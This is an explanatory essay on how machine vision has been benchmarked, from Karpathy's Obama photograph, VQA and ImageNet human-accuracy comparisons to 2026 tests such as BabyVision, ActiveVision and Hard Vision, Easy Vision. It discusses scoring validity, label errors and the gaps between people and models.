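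Another option is to test models on less familiar jokes. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of memes in Bangla, includes one that uses an image of Obama putting a medal on himself. GPT-5.2 interpreted it as being about someone who ends up eating the breakfast he brought. Phi-4 described a guest who turns away a person wearing a mask, and Grok-4.1 described a lesson about hard work, in which lazy people have to bring home a light bulb. All three recognised Obama, but their explanations of the joke conflict. This is weaker evidence about vision than it looks, because the humour depends on the Bangla text, and a model that misreads one word may get the joke wrong however well it understands people.

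Karpathy did not treat AI's success in interpreting the photograph as a sign that human-level AI had arrived. *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) quotes him as saying that the remaining problems were "surmountable, but they're still difficult" and that it "just feels like a decade to me." In 2012 he had used failure on the picture as evidence that AI was far from human ability, but success on it turned out to be much weaker evidence that AI was close. The two positions are consistent because interpreting such a scene can be necessary for human-level AI without being sufficient.

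### Turning interpretation into a score

Even an unfamiliar photograph is only one item, and a benchmark needs many. Karpathy also gave no rule for marking answers.

The obvious way to score a program's explanation is to compare it with explanations collected from people. *CaRGo-T* (2026) does this for funny images. In one example, the human explanation is that wearing high heels for fashion causes the wearer a lot of physical discomfort. A program could say the same thing in almost entirely different words, and its score would then depend on the measure. When GPT-4o was prompted with the paper's method and five worked examples, its explanations scored 0.03 out of 1 on BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, and 0.89 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. It is unclear how well either score reflects whether a program understands a joke.

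Multiple-choice answers are trivial to mark. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) gives a model a cartoon from the New Yorker's caption contest with five captions and asks which one belongs to it. A second task gives two captions and asks which one people found funnier. However, guessing scores 20% on the first task and 50% on the second. A model can also choose correctly on the first task without understanding the joke, for example if the cartoon shows a dog and only one caption mentions a dog.

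Geman, Geman and colleagues (2015) designed a test around yes-or-no questions in *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems*. Their complaint about existing contests was much like Karpathy's. Donald Geman told Vice's *eye robot the turing test for computer vision* that "the bar is too low", since many competitions only checked how well a program could put a box around bicycles, cars or people. Stuart Geman also thought it might be time to raise the bar (Brown University, 2015).

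For the picture of the man with the bolt cutters, the first question might be whether there is a person in a certain part of the image, and the next whether there is only one. Once a person has been singled out, the questions turn to his properties, such as whether he is crouching, and later to his relations to other things, such as whether he is touching the bicycle. The team calls such a sequence a story line. A program proposes each question, and a human operator either gives the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous. The vision system then takes the test one question at a time. The questions have a fixed form, so the system doesn't need to understand ordinary English.

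The program asks only questions for which yes and no are about equally likely, given the answers to all the earlier ones. It estimates these probabilities from a set of training images. If 95% of crouching people in street scenes have shoes on, it won't ask whether a crouching person is wearing shoes. A system without access to the picture will therefore get about half the answers right, however much information it has about streets, and its chance of getting twenty in a row is about one in a million. Geman and colleagues describe the test as "only about vision" in this sense.

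This does not exclude knowledge altogether. Reliably answering whether Nicholson has noticed the foot requires both the picture and some knowledge of people. But an operator might well reject that question as ambiguous, and the story lines deal with objects, properties and relationships. The test gains a clear marking rule by leaving out much of what interested Karpathy. *A Restricted Visual Turing Test for Deep Scene and Event Understanding* (2015) kept the story lines and moved to video from several overlapping cameras, which at least brings in events.

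Stuart Geman acknowledged another limitation in Neuroscience News' *Researchers Develop ‘Visual Turing Test’*, saying, "As researchers, we tend to 'teach to the test'." He suggested moving the test just out of reach of current systems. This keeps a benchmark useful for comparing systems, but choosing a test because it is hard for today's programs doesn't show that it measures understanding.

### Visual question answering

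Most researchers instead let people ask whatever they liked. In visual question answering, a program answers a question in ordinary language about an image, such as what is between the cat and the sofa, or why the girl is crying. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) said that a program that answered arbitrary questions as well as people do would arguably have solved much of computer vision. *Hard to Cheat* (2015) expected such a test to be harder to cheat on than Turing's original test.

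*Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* (2014) again raised the difficulty of deciding which answers are right, noting that people answered questions about real photographs inconsistently. One response was to ask judges whether an answer seemed human. For *Are You Talking to a Machine?* (2015), twelve judges looked at 3,000 answers, some from people and some from programs, along with the images and questions. They took 64.7% of the main program's answers to be human. This test measures whether an answer is plausible, but a plausible answer can be wrong. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) took imitation further by checking whether a program names the same three objects in a scene as a person would, or moves its gaze in a similar way. It found that programs came close to passing, so they resemble people on these tasks, but this does not show whether they understand the scene.

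Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, made a virtue of the disagreement. They collected ten people's answers to each question and scored a program's answer by how many of the ten agreed with it:

score = the smaller of 1 and (number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3)

An answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people asked gave the same one. Suppose that eight people looking at Souza's photograph said "hallway" and two said "locker room", which is correct. A program that answered "hallway" would get 1, and one that answered "locker room" would get about 0.67. This is harmless for most questions, since people rarely agree on a mistake. But the benchmark measures agreement with a group of people, so a program would lose marks for a correct answer that fewer than three of them gave.

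### Answering without looking

A more damaging problem was that programs could do well without the picture. Antol and colleagues tested a version of their program that received only the question, and it scored about 50%. Their best program, which also received the picture, scored about 58%. People scored about 83% with the picture and 41% when they had to guess without it. Seeing the picture therefore raised people's scores by about 42 points and the program's by fewer than 8.

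The blind program guessed better than people did because it had been trained on the answers to hundreds of thousands of similar questions and had learned what the people who wrote them tended to ask. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2017) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that began "How many". If a question began "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest scored 87%, because people seldom ask about things that aren't there.

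So the original score had poor construct validity, meaning that it did not reliably measure the ability it was said to measure. A rise from 50% to 55% could have come from better image understanding or from learning what questioners tend to ask.

Goyal and colleagues repaired the dataset by pairing its images. For each picture and question, they showed people 24 similar pictures and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the first picture shows a man playing tennis, its partner might show a man playing baseball. A program that can't see the images has to give the same answer for both, so it can be right about at most one picture in each pair. This made guessing without the image less successful, but a program that did so still scored about 44% on the new version, while the best program with the image scored about 62%. By 2022, Alayrac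 and colleagues' Flamingo had reached 82% after being trained specifically for this benchmark.

The Flamingo paper also reports the old problem in individual answers, where the model sometimes gave an answer that was likely from the wording of the question but wrong for the picture. An irrelevant question could cause the same behaviour, and the model often guessed when the image did not contain the answer. The paper suggests that the language model was partly responsible. It gave Flamingo its knowledge of the world, but also allowed it to produce answers without using the image.

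More capable language models make the problem worse because they have more general knowledge to draw on. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without images on MMMU, a set of university-level questions that come with pictures and diagrams. Some of the questions could be answered from general knowledge, and the paper suggests that others had leaked into training data. The same could be true of Karpathy's photograph, since a question that mentions Obama and a scale may be enough for a model to reproduce the whole story.

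In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed that benchmark designers look for such weaknesses before others do. A designer splits the test questions into several groups, trains a language model on the text and answers of all but one group, and tests it on the remaining group without images. Repeating this for every group shows which questions the model can answer from patterns in the text, and the designer can then remove them. They found exploitable patterns in all four benchmarks they examined, including ones meant specifically to test vision.

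Another approach is to train the model to trust the image. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) uses scenes that contradict common sense. In one, a plastic shower caddy dents the kitchen floor while a cast-iron bathtub hangs from a cabinet knob without straining it, and the model has to agree that the caddy is heavier. The model is prompted to ignore what it knows about the real world. Although the aim is to make the model trust images, this training item contains only a written description of one, on the assumption that the training will carry over. A model that learned to ignore its knowledge too thoroughly would fail on Souza's photograph, because finding the barely visible scale and predicting Nicholson's confusion both require knowing how the real world works.

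A test can also make general knowledge less useful by asking about things that are hard to put into words. *Position* (2025) introduces the Turing Eye Test, 490 images of tasks that are easy to check by looking but hard to describe in text. They include distorted letters on curved surfaces, fused Chinese characters and the dotted plates that doctors use to test for colour blindness. General knowledge is little help to a program that has to find a number among coloured dots without seeing them. But a colour-blindness plate also contains no joke to understand and no people whose beliefs a viewer has to work out. Excluding answers from general knowledge more thoroughly therefore makes a test less like the photograph that Karpathy found so discouraging.

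## ImageNet: what passing human accuracy meant

In 2012 Karpathy complained that the ImageNet contest only asked programs to name an object in each picture. Programs weren't yet good even at that, and the 2011 winner failed on a quarter of the pictures despite having five guesses for each. By February 2015 several programs had scored better than the best person anyone had tested, Karpathy himself, who had spent a week labelling pictures and become "very good at identifying breeds of dogs." Claims of superhuman accuracy followed.

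### Nineteen years of labelling

Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng started ImageNet at Princeton because they thought object recognition needed more data rather than cleverer models. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into a hierarchy of concepts, so that "German shepherd" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal".

The hard part was checking the pictures. Li and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, their slides for the contest's closing workshop in 2017, describe a first plan to pay undergraduates. With 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, three people to check every picture and two pictures a second, the work would take

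40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds, or about 19 years

for one person who never slept. They also considered letting programs do some of the sorting, but decided that a dataset made this way could only be as good as the best programs of the time. Finally they turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked pictures for them between 2007 and 2010.

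*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's pictures were collected and labelled. The team searched for the name of each concept on several search engines, in English and in translation, and collected the results. Workers then read a definition of the concept and marked the pictures that contained it. Several workers voted on each picture. The number of votes varied by category because people agree more readily on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

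The yearly contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used 1,000 of these categories. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures and submitted answers for at least 100,000 others, whose labels the organisers withheld. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to about 120, to test whether programs could make fine distinctions.

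### Five guesses per picture

Each picture had one official label, even if it showed several things on the list. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contained an apple, a program that answered "apple" would be marked wrong despite correctly naming something in the picture. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. A program that answered "apple, fig, strawberry, lemon, pomegranate" would pass, because one of the five matches the label. The top-5 error is the percentage of pictures for which none of the five guesses matches the label. The stricter top-1 error counts only the first guess, so the same answer would fail.

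Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning top-5 errors up to 2014, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives those for 2015 and 2017. Li and Deng put the 2016 figure at about 3%.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision, later known as AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
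| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won in 2012. The runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%, about the same as the 2011 winner's.

Most of the earlier entrants chose by hand what their programs would measure in each small patch of a picture, such as the directions in which brightness changed, and a learning procedure then sorted pictures by those measurements. The Toronto team's program also learned what to measure. It was a convolutional neural network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A filter with the weights −1 and 1 subtracts each pixel from the next one, which is also a step in Marr's method of finding edges. Marr worked out in advance what his edge finder should compute, whereas the Toronto network adjusted its weights a little at a time to reduce its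 errors on the training pictures. Later layers applied filters to the output of earlier ones, so they could respond to larger patterns, such as an eye or a wheel.

The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, and the team trained it on graphics processors (GPUs). They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any one part. Most entrants in 2013 used convolutional networks, and by 2014 nearly all did.

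### How Karpathy got 5.1%

When GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry, reached a 6.7% error rate in 2014, nobody knew how well a person would do. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, describes how he tried to find out. He built a web page that showed a picture beside the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. He considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers or undergraduates, then asked people in his laboratory to label pictures. The task was too hard even for colleagues who worked on the contest. He used GoogLeNet's guesses to cut the list to about 100 categories, but people still had error rates of 13 to 15%.

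Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the ImageNet test set, at about one a minute. His top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. A second person practised on 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0%. The human error rate of "about 5%" that people still quote is one expert's score after a good deal of practice.

The estimate of human error could easily have been different. Russakovsky and colleagues took 204 pictures that both people had labelled and counted an answer as right if either person got it right. Human error fell to 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9% on the same pictures. Karpathy guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%. In a February 2015 update, he wrote that "Human accuracy is not a point", because it depends on how much effort and expertise people bring.

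By then programs had passed Karpathy's score. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet as the first, but ResNet didn't win the contest until later that year. Microsoft had announced a milestone on 10 February, in Eckel's *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* (2015), and four days later Karpathy mentioned several results better than his own.

### Dog breeds and quills

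On 1,500 pictures, Karpathy made about 76 errors (5.1%) and GoogLeNet made about 102 (6.8%). Only 30 pictures were missed by both, so most of their mistakes were on different pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the mistakes by cause.

| Cause of the error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not realising that the category was on the list | 18 | – |
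| Too few example pictures of the category | 4 | – |
| Several listed objects in one picture | 12 | 24 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed the colours or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Painting, toy, statue or shadow of the object | 0 | 6 |

GoogLeNet missed an ant on a flower stem and a quill in someone's hand. A person can infer the quill from a few feathers near the hand, much as a viewer infers the scale in the Obama photograph. People were also better at recognizing rotated and partly hidden objects. Karpathy, however, could be misled by having few examples. He might rule out a brown Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, if all 13 examples had black coats.

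Some people who argued about this online at the time thought machine vision was nearly solved, since a program could do in milliseconds what took Karpathy a minute. Others replied that hardly any of his errors were failures of vision, while most of the program's were. Missing small or oddly lit objects would be a far worse handicap in everyday life than mixing up terriers.

The second side has the stronger argument, though it goes a little too far. Forgetting that a category exists is a failure of memory, and so is not having seen enough Kelpies. Without the 22 errors of these two kinds, Karpathy's error rate would have been about 3.6%. But telling two similar breeds apart in a clear photograph takes good eyesight as well as knowledge, and GoogLeNet was better at it. How much this matters depends on the categories. The organisers chose dog breeds for about one in eight of them, and 120 kinds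 of kitchen utensil would probably have suited people better.

### When the label is wrong

Once error rates fall to a few per cent, the quality of the labels starts to matter. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures and found only five wrong labels, or 0.3%. However, the Mechanical Turk workers had only confirmed that a proposed object was in the picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that nobody had asked them to choose the best label from the whole list, so a label can be true but still an odd choice. For example, "picket fence" is the official label for a picture of a wedding party with a groom, a gown and a bow tie in the foreground.

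Later checks found more problems with the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared the official labels for the 50,000 validation pictures, which entrants use to tune their programs, with labels proposed by a set of models. All the models agreed with the official label on about half of the pictures, and five people reviewed each of the other 24,889. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an estimate that about 20% of the validation labels are wrong. Much of the gap between 0.3% and 20% probably comes from the question each group asked, since a label passes "is there a fence here?" much more easily than "is 'fence' the right label?"

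*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a review of the best models' remaining mistakes. Nearly half were acceptable alternative labels, but about 40% were mistakes that human reviewers could readily identify. The top-5 rule helped with pictures of several objects, but it also let programs pass without making some distinctions. ImageNet's list of labels has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five and be certain to be marked correct.

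### New pictures of the same kind

A program that sees as well as a person should do about as well on new photographs as on old ones of the same sort. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original team had used, from about the same years, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Models from the whole history of the contest all did worse on the new set. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess and from 96% to 90% with five guesses, and the second drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

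An obvious suspicion is that researchers had tuned their models to the old test. They had been using the same validation pictures for years, and a design that happened to suit those pictures would survive whether or not it was better in general. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues found that first-guess accuracy on the two sets closely followed a straight line:

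new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 60% on the old pictures scores about 46% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% scores about 69%. A 20-point improvement on the old pictures therefore becomes about 22 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The progress was real, but the accuracy levels did not carry over to the new pictures. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder because of small differences in how workers had selected them. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old ones.

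In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested whether people also found the new pictures harder, and ran a much more careful human comparison than Karpathy's. Five of the researchers trained for weeks on 3,000 pictures. They wrote a labelling guide, consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience, and had 100 example pictures per category, compared with Karpathy's 13. Each then labelled 2,000 pictures, half old and half new, with one guess per picture. A guess counted as right if it matched any label that the reviewers judged correct for the picture.

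| | Old pictures | New pictures | Old, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Best person on the old pictures | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Weakest person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |

The best model, which was trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored six points lower on the new set, while no person's score changed by more than one point. On inanimate objects, even the weakest person beat the model. There were ten pictures that all five people got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, and 27 that all 72 models got wrong, mostly of objects, including a cup and a nail.

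All five people had co-written the study and had a strong interest in doing well. Three of them had reviewed the labels of the same pictures before taking a six-month break. The other two had never seen the pictures, but they also beat the best model. All five did 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy began. Models had been able to beat Karpathy's 5.1% partly because he had practised on so few pictures.

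### Strange angles and short glimpses

Most ImageNet photographs came from people who wanted others to recognise what they had photographed, so objects tend to appear the right way up and in their usual surroundings. A program might therefore identify a frying pan partly from the cooker beneath it. To remove such clues, researchers at MIT built ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unexpected places and at unusual angles. Gordon (2023) recounts in *Image recognition accuracy* that ObjectNet exposed a gap between models' scores on standard test sets and their performance in real settings, and that models improved after researchers began to use it.

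People have some trouble with odd angles too, at least when they only glance at an object. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), 24 people saw pictures of objects for 40 or 150 milliseconds, then saw them again for as long as they liked. With unlimited time, they found the task very easy and took two seconds on average. So a fair comparison between people and programs has to specify how long the people may look.

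In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured a picture's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, which is how long people need to see it before they can identify the object correctly. They showed people pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and asked them to choose the object from 50 options. After more than 200,000 trials, they found that both test sets consisted mostly of pictures that people recognise very quickly. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on these easy pictures, but their advantage was smaller on the hard ones.

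An average score can hide this. Suppose that 90% of the pictures in a test set are easy and 10% are hard enough that people have to look twice. A model that gets 90% of the easy pictures and 40% of the hard ones scores 85%. If its successor gets 98% of the easy ones and still 40% of the hard ones, it scores 92.2%, a gain of about seven points with no improvement on the hard pictures.

However, viewing time measures difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for programs. Karpathy spent several minutes on some dogs that GoogLeNet recognised at once. Shankar and colleagues found at least a partial match between the two kinds of difficulty. Their best model scored 96.2% on the old pictures that people had labelled within a minute, slightly above its overall 95.5%. The people's scores rose more on these pictures, with four of the five scoring over 98%.

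### Object recognition since the contest

Recht, Shankar and Mayo measured weaknesses in models that are now between three and fourteen years old. Their results show that the claims of 2015 were premature, but they aren't evidence about the models of 2026. Naming the main object in an ordinary photograph is now routine, and multimodal models can do it without a fixed list of categories. ImageNet is saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for the benchmark to separate them. *Introduction to Computer Vision* treats ImageNet as having essentially served its purpose. Researchers still use it to test new kinds of network, as in *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), because they can compare the results with more than a decade of earlier ones.

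Li and Deng did not think in 2017 that the contest had brought machines to human-level understanding. Their closing slides illustrated what was still missing with a scale prank like the one in the Obama photograph.

### What the rest of AI took from ImageNet

ImageNet influenced how people build AI much more than its modest task would suggest. Li and Deng had expected the dataset to become a benchmark and bring breakthroughs in object recognition, but they listed the revival of neural networks as an unexpected outcome. The WordNet hierarchy around which they had organised the dataset mattered much less, and relatively few researchers used it.

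Neural networks had existed for decades, but many researchers doubted that they could compete on realistic problems. A ten-point lead on a public test with hidden answers was hard to explain away, and anyone could train on the same data and try to match it. *Academic competitions* (2023) describes the contest as a "catalyst and solid test bed" for the new techniques rather than their source.

Several of these techniques had little to do with images. GPUs speed up the arithmetic of any neural network, and dropout also works on networks that process text or sound. ResNet's main idea was the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. This makes very deep networks easier to train. Large language models use residual connections throughout, and so did Flamingo's extra layers. Researchers also got used to training a network on a large general dataset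 and then adapting it to a task with fewer examples, which is how most language models are built today.

Using images helped mainly because labelled data was easy to collect. A worker could check a photograph in half a second, and nobody needed special training to recognise a teapot. It would have been much harder to collect a million labelled examples of good legal reasoning in 2009. Images also suited convolution, because a teapot looks much the same in any part of the frame and the same filter can be used to detect it everywhere. But convolution is the part of the 2012 network that most language models don't use. Speech recognition was also moving to deep neural networks around then, so a speech transcription contest might have provided the same evidence, perhaps a few years later.

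## Tests of basic seeing on the models of 2026

With ImageNet saturated, researchers have gone back to tasks that seem easier than naming objects. In 2026 they asked multimodal models to follow a line through a tangle, count the blocks in a pile and find the odd shape in a grid. People rarely get these wrong, but the models of January and July mostly failed. By September, one new model matched people on some kinds of basic seeing but was still far behind on others.

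### Puzzles for children

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 388 puzzles that need careful looking but little knowledge or language. They took about 100 examples from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar pictures. They threw out pictures that contained a lot of text or depended on cultural knowledge, and kept a puzzle only if two experts agreed on the answer. About a third of the questions are multiple choice.

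In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the solver has to match each item to its bin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro described the cup's line as running down the left side and along the bottom, but it had switched lines at a crossing, so it swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

Sixteen adults with university degrees did all 388 puzzles and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, scored 14.2%. Scores varied widely by type of puzzle.

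| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Choose the view of a solid from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Find the one that differs | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Count the blocks in a pile | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find the ones that are the same | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

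Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points, or four puzzles, below the six-year-olds. The three-year-olds did worse than Gemini 3 Pro but better than most of the other models, although the paper's summary says that even three-year-olds solve the tasks "effortlessly". Some of these children may have had trouble with the questions rather than the pictures, since questions in the full benchmark average 26 words.

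*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on ten tasks of 50 questions each. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3%, while GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 67.3%. GPT-5 did best on the visual memory tasks (82%) and worst on the tracking tasks (48%). Three children are enough to show that a six-year-old can do the tasks, but too few to establish what a typical six-year-old would score.

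The January scores on BabyVision are already out of date. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba reports 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, compared with 28.9% for its predecessor of the same size. When the team let the new model write and run its own code, the score rose to 85.6%. NVIDIA lists 85.7% for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which also used code.

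Those last two scores are less than nine points below the adults', but the adults worked by eye alone. A short program can find the odd shape by cutting a grid into cells and comparing them pixel by pixel. The 65.7% score is therefore the fairer comparison with people. It is 28 points below the adults' score, while the best model in January was 44 points below.

### Following a rope

Puzzles like the tangled lines are hard to solve in a single look. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for active observation, which means looking at an image repeatedly and using what was just seen to guide the next look. People do this constantly. Eye-tracking studies have found that a person's gaze takes a different path over the same painting depending on the question they are trying to answer.

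ActiveVision, released in July, has 17 tasks with five pictures each, 85 items in all. In one item, a rope runs from a green "S" through a series of crossings, and the solver has to list the labelled points along it in order, starting from the "S".

A person starts at the S and follows the rope to the first crossing, where four strands meet. The person came in on one of them, and the rope leaves on whichever of the other three continues its curve. The person has to identify that strand before knowing where to look for the next label. Suppose the correct list is D, A, F, B, E, C. Someone who takes the wrong strand after A may still answer D, A, E, C even when the labels are perfectly clear, because the error affects the rest of the list.

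Describing the picture first doesn't help much. "The rope starts at the top left, loops round twice and ends near the bottom" may be true, but it doesn't specify any of the crossings. Zhang and colleagues made all 17 tasks hard to put into words by using arbitrary positions, shapes and paths. Twenty scattered dots, for example, form 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction, which is too much to fit into a sentence or two.

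To make an item, a program draws the exact curves, which determines the right answer, and an image generator then repaints the drawing as a realistic photograph. The generator might add a crossing or lose a loop, making the stored answer wrong for the picture. Three people scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%, taking about half a minute per item, which would be very unlikely if many of the pictures no longer matched their answers.

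The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%) and got none right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five items and Claude Fable 5 solved three. The gap between these scores and 96% is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the models means little because there were so few items. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's score, for example, runs from about 6% to 19%.

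In 18 runs with different models and settings, the models' tracing answers mostly went wrong within the first step or two, and no route was correct to the end, so strict scoring doesn't explain their failure. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it was completely right, which could give a low score even to a model that traces fairly well. The shortest routes in three of the tracing tasks have six steps, so a model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete only 0.9⁶ = 53% of them, and fewer of the longer ones.

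Their other errors also had a pattern. On counting tasks, the models undercounted, and by more as the true number rose. On two tasks that involve identifying which parts of two panels differ, GPT-5.5 at its three highest reasoning settings answered "none" nearly every time, missing every real difference and never reporting a false one.

More reasoning made little difference. Increasing GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6% and multiplied the cost per item almost a hundredfold. With no reasoning, it scored the same as when it received the question without the picture.

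Letting models write code helped more. Zhang and colleagues set up three coding agents, models that write programs, run them and look at the results over many steps. The agent built on Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, the one on GPT-5.5 37.6% and the one on Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. They did best on items that can be reduced to measurement, such as counting copies of a given shape. Of the 25 tracing items, the Fable 5 agent solved ten, the GPT-5.5 agent one and the Opus 4.8 agent three.

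One failure shows how code can go wrong without any mistake in the reasoning. The picture showed beads joined by strands on cobblestones, and the task was to count the enclosed regions. For a connected network without stray crossings, Euler's formula gives

enclosed regions = strands − beads + 1

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the answer was 10. The agent's program failed to distinguish part of the network from the cracks between the stones and found 67 strands and 56 beads, which gives 12. In a hedge maze, another agent's program classified a shadowed piece of hedge as a path and drew a route through it. The agent had the drawing, and a glance at it would have exposed the error, but it submitted the route anyway. Code can replace some of the looking, but someone still has to check the result by eye.

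### Interpreting a picture and measuring it

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since July. The broadest test of the newer models is *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), which ran six models on 55 benchmarks in September and grouped the results into 34 abilities. It compared the models with people and with other systems, mostly specialist models, wherever a score could be found. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of the six on 32 of the 34 abilities. Some of its scores are shown below.

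| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 | – |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 95.8 | – |
| Visual mathematics | 92.5 | 78.7 | – |
| 3D and multi-view reasoning | 89.6 | 94.1 | – |
| Finding objects with boxes | 89.1 | – | 78.4 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 86.1 | 96.5 | – |
| Outlining objects in video | 84.5 | – | 91.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 | – |
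| Recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | 61.1 |
| Locating things in satellite images | 26.4 | – | 75.5 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | 57.1 |

The recognition score of 77.0 seems low, given that models had reached 96% on ImageNet years earlier when allowed five guesses. The choice of tests probably explains the difference. Rasheed and colleagues preferred benchmarks on which current models still had room to improve, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra fails to recognise common objects a quarter of the time. For the same reason, the 34 scores are not a fair sample of everything a model can see, and their average would not be very informative.

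The human column also needs to be read with care, because its scores come from separate benchmarks, each of which tested its own group of people. The column therefore doesn't represent any single person or profession. On questions about medical images, the human score is 45.5, compared with 86.0 for GPT-6 Astra, but on microscopy and pathology the human score is 82.0.

On tissue slides, the model could often find a cell nucleus and outline it accurately, but it had much more trouble identifying its type. The difficulty lies in the specialised visual knowledge this requires, and general medical knowledge was evidently not enough.

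The models were also weak at measuring and copying. When GPT-6 Astra reconstructed a scene in three dimensions from several views, its error was 2.3 times that of a specialist model. When it worked with an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the result showed five pins instead of four and a different lane number. The image looked plausible, which makes this kind of error easy to miss. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that the models have advanced further in understanding pictures than in measuring or reproducing them, much as earlier tests had found for GPT-4o.

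To read a professional chart such as a survival curve, a reader has to know what the curve represents and see exactly where it drops. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports scores on a benchmark of such charts of 71.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the more general documents and charts that Rasheed and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8, above the human score of 89.3. The professional charts also require knowledge of the field and several steps of reasoning, so imprecise seeing may account for only part of the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores.

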